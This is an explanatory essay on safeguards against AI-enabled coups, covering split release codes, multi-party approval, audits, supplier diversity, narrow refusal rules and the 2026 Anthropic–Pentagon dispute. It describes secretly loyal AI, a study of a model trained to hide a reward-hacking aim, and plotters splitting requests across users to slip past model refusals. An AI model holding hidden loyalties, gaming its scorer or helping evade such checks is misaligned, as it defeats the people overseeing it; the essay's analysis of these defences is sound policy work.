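A government could enforce a two-party rule on a drone fleet by splitting the fleet's release code among several officials. In 1979 the cryptographers Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently showed how to split a secret among several people so that none can work it out alone. If the code is 7, a computer could pick the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, give the president the point (1, 10), the speaker of parliament (2, 13) and the chief justice (3, 16), and then erase the line. Any two of them can redraw the line and see that it crosses the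 vertical axis at 7. One official alone learns nothing about the code, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use far larger numbers. The method protects only the release code, though, and an engineer who can replace the drones' software can remove the check for it.

Torges worries about three kinds of attacker: outsiders who hack in, insiders who plan a coup, and misaligned AI inside the force. The safeguards work better against some of these than others.

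| Safeguard | Outside hacker | Insider planning a coup | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Can't forge orders | Unaffected if he has the authority to give orders | Can't issue orders beyond its authority |
| Containment | Gets only part of the force | Gets only part of the force, unless he commands all of it | Takes only part of the force with it |
| Soundness of command | Needs more than one stolen account | Needs a second approval, or machines that don't refuse | Needs people to approve what it proposes |

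Commanders welcome integrity and containment because both keep enemies and faulty machines from taking control of their drones. Soundness constrains the commander himself, so a leader who is already thinking about a coup won't agree to it. Torges notes that the commander typically has to agree before anyone can introduce it.

Forethought hopes to win agreement before AI-run armies exist, while nobody knows who will be in power when they do. A president in her last term might gladly restrict her successors. Requiring two approvals would also protect a president from a hacker who had stolen her credentials. That argument may be easier to make to a president who trusts herself not to misuse these forces.

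Forethought suggests that orders to military AI should pass through several officers or need the approval of several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. A second approver is useful only if the first can't dismiss him. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order that evening. Requiring several approvals would be too slow against incoming missiles, but a country could let one commander defend against an attack and still require two approvals before any machine entered its capital.

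### Making the machines harder to corrupt

Dividing control among several people achieves little if the AI is secretly loyal to someone else. To address this, Forethought first proposes rules on what people may use AI to do. Companies could write the rules into a model's specification, which guides its training, or into their contracts with governments. The rules would require AI to follow the law, take no part in coups, and refuse to help anyone bypass a developer's security or plant a secret loyalty. They would bar officials from using government AI to serve a political party's interests. Once AI could design powerful weapons, neither a private firm nor a small group of officials could use it to do so without outside oversight.

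Telling AI to follow the law isn't enough, because some steps towards a coup may be legal. Forethought thinks these could include planting a secret loyalty in an AI system. A plotter can also spread requests across several users and days. One user might ask on Monday which bridges into the capital can carry heavy vehicles, and another might ask on Thursday who runs the night shift at the state broadcaster. A model that processes each request separately has little reason to refuse. Forethought therefore wants developers to keep logs and review them later alongside information about each user's job.

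*Audits* are meant to uncover aims that a model conceals in ordinary tests. In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find this hidden aim. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. This supports Forethought's demand that auditors get deep access, including to the training code and its full change history. But it is weak evidence that an audit would catch a secret loyalty in superintelligence, because the model's aim showed in habits such as putting chocolate in recipes, and the model was not a far more capable system trying to outwit the auditors.

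Developers can also take a digital fingerprint of a model when its training ends. This is a short number calculated from all the model's parameters, and in practice any change to them produces a different number. If several organisations keep a copy of the fingerprint, they can later confirm that nobody has tampered with the model. The fingerprint won't reveal a loyalty planted during training, so Forethought proposes that different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work.

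An army would be harder to capture through a hidden loyalty in its machines if it bought them from several independent suppliers. If each supplier independently has a 4 per cent chance of providing disloyal machines, an army that buys from only one has a 4 per cent chance of a wholly disloyal force. If it buys equally from five, the chance that at least a fifth of its machines are disloyal rises to 18 per cent (1 − 0.96⁵), but the chance that most of them are falls to about 0.06 per cent.

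A disloyal fifth of the machines could still win if the loyal ones stood idle, just as a tenth of the army with secret loyalties won in Davidson's example. The suppliers must also be independent in practice. Five companies that train on text from the same older model could all inherit its faults, and a single orchestrator program could put all their machines under one person's orders again.

### Would refusal give developers a veto?

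An AI that refused to take part in a coup would be the closest substitute for a soldier who refused. But at present, the company that makes the AI largely decides what it will refuse to do. Voters can't remove a chief executive whose drones won't fight a war he dislikes, the way they can remove a president who misuses an army.

Forethought recommends contracts that give both the company and the government a veto over particularly dangerous projects or deployments. A veto before deployment is easier to defend than one in combat, because a government can look for another supplier if a company refuses in advance, but a brigade whose drones stop during a battle may lose the battle.

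Torges's answer is to limit refusals to narrow criteria such as legality. A legislature could write a short public list of things that no military machine may do, and forbid either the president or the manufacturer to change it on its own. The manufacturer would then be following a law, as a carmaker does when it fits seat belts. The list might include preventing the legislature from meeting. That rule would have forbidden a machine to seal off the National Assembly in Seoul in 2024 whether or not President Yoon's decree was valid, so the machine would not have had to judge the decree.

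A plotter can work around a short list of forbidden actions, for example by arresting legislators at home or cutting off their phones so that they never hear about the vote. A longer list would cover more of these tricks, but would need more interpretation and give more power to whoever interpreted it. A narrow rule would still take away the quickest method, and delay has often defeated coups.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

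AI suppliers can try to limit military use of their models, as Anthropic did in a 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic was negotiating a contract worth up to $200 million and wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It doubted the technology's reliability and worried about the ethical and civil effects of AI surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and would not let a private vendor decide how the armed forces used it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

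The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which are among the tools a single controller would most want, though the dispute wasn't about coups. The Pentagon also had a respectable democratic argument, since elected legislators, rather than Anthropic's managers, make the law.

The government went well beyond looking for another supplier. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic provide its technology. Days later, on 27 February, he declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. He also required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. President Trump ordered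 every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

Anthropic sued in two courts, and so far each side has won one case.

- *San Francisco.* On 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation. If the Pentagon had real security concerns, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude". The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* adds that the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims and blocked the designation permanently. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic had no back door into the models it had supplied for national security systems.
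- *Washington.* On 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different rule. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that one judge dissented. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) gives the majority's reasoning. By its own account, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would change the model to block work that the contract allowed. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the rule concerned its conduct and not its motives.

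After the September ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't stop other federal agencies from using Claude. Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering its options, including further review.

The Washington ruling poses a problem for Forethought's plan. The court accepted a developer's ability to build refusals into its systems as grounds for excluding it, so a company that trained drones to refuse to take part in a coup might also be excluded unless a contract or law required the refusal. Lin's ruling gives such a company only limited protection, because she also thought the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

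The dispute also shows that two of Forethought's remedies conflict. Using several suppliers makes a secret loyalty less dangerous, but it also lets a government drop the one with the strictest terms. One company's refusal may therefore only move the contract to a competitor. Legal limits that applied to every supplier would avoid this.

### What governments have adopted

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* lists the companies as Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and audits, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but the companies signed voluntarily and it seems to have no legal force.

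The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their AI works as its designers intended. They also promised to try to stop it from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. These promises are much better suited to accidents, such as the July attack on Hugging Face, than to a plot. If a chief executive secretly makes a model loyal to himself, the model is working as its designer intended, and any hacking he orders is intended too. The promises also don't restrict what a government does with the AI it buys.

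On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force that commands no troops. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The task force is meant to help keep America ahead in AI and to consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

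Clayton has said that the task force will examine existing law and consider what Congress could do. He pointed to finance, where regulators and the industry developed risk models together. But Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, and El Cronista found that nothing published so far gives the task force a role in enforcing the accord. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, so it could hardly restrain a president who wanted an army loyal to himself.

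Little binding law covers automated forces. The Cipher Brief notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires rigorous testing of hardware and software. But the directive is the Pentagon's own policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that armies have deployed AI weapons faster than rules have adapted, and that the existing rules were not designed for modern AI.

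The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 offers some protection in the United States. It restricts the use of the armed forces to enforce the law at home, and nothing suggests that drones fall outside it. But the Insurrection Act lets the president make exceptions. The European Union's AI Act is binding and broad, but it exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. The UN General Assembly has voted for talks on autonomous weapons, but its resolutions don't bind states, and governments had not agreed on a treaty by the end of 2025. None of these measures limits how much of a country's armed force one person may command through machines.

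The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, to keep human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. It also calls for nuclear powers to discuss automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Like the existing pledges, such a commitment would not restrain a leader who ordered a launch alone unless it also specified how many people must agree.

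### A democratic lead or defences for everyone

A country that adopted every safeguard at home could still face a foreign ruler who alone controlled AI-run forces. Amodei and Aschenbrenner want democracies to stay ahead of any such ruler. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would protect itself through military superiority and attract more countries by sharing the benefits of AI, such as new medicines. Aschenbrenner adds that a comfortable lead would let the coalition slow down if its AI looked unsafe. He thinks China might accept limits once it saw that it couldn't win, in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

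The strategy could create the danger it is supposed to prevent. China would have to rely on the promises of a coalition that was about to become much stronger, and Patell and Guest showed how little such promises can be trusted. China might race harder or attack the coalition's data centres. A larger lead would also mean that someone planning a coup in the leading democracy had more to gain.

Amodei argued that democracies should have the strongest AI, but he also wants limits on what they do with it because he recognises the danger within democracies. The United States later penalised his company, Anthropic, for insisting on two restrictions, which suggests that such limits are hard to keep.

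A coalition could divide control among its members. Forethought mentions as a precedent the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945. The requirement ended in January 1948, when the United States had bombs and Britain did not, and Congress disliked the idea of a foreign veto. Such an agreement may not last once one ally no longer needs the other.

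Vitalik Buterin proposed making everyone harder to conquer in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. He called the approach "d/acc", where *d* stands for defence, decentralisation or democracy and *acc* for acceleration. Developers and governments would speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and spread them widely. These include protection from disease, secure software, tools for checking information, and local supplies of energy and other essentials. Anyone trying to rule the world would then face thousands of towns that were hard to infect, hack or starve. An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to trust whoever is in the lead in AI.

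Its main weakness is that many defensive tools, unlike air filters, can also arm small groups. An interceptor drone can carry its explosive into a crowd, and AI that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for thieves. A dozen extremists with no hope of governing the world could still do terrible damage with such tools.

Forethought treats this as a trade-off between two risks. If only one actor has a dangerous capability, the risk of a coup is very high, and if everyone has it, terrorists and hostile states have it too. It recommends sharing with several trusted bodies in between, and different arrangements for different abilities:

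- *Weapons design* stays restricted, but several government bodies oversee it.
- *Hacking* goes first to the people who protect critical systems, and several parties watch how they use it.
- *AI research* is open to a developer's employees and its auditors, so that no executive alone knows how to hide a loyalty.
- *Strategic advice* is generally available to the public. If that would be too dangerous, all political parties and some foreign governments still get it.

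This addresses much of the objection to Buterin's proposal, but it depends more on authority than his does, because somebody must choose the trusted bodies.

Buterin has accepted that defences might not be ready in time. In 2025 he suggested, as an emergency measure, that large AI chips should run only if three international bodies signed a new permit every week. The permit would cover all such chips or none, so no government could keep its own running while switching off everyone else's. Every major chipmaker would have to cooperate, and a country with a secret stock of unrestricted chips would gain a lead whenever the others stopped.
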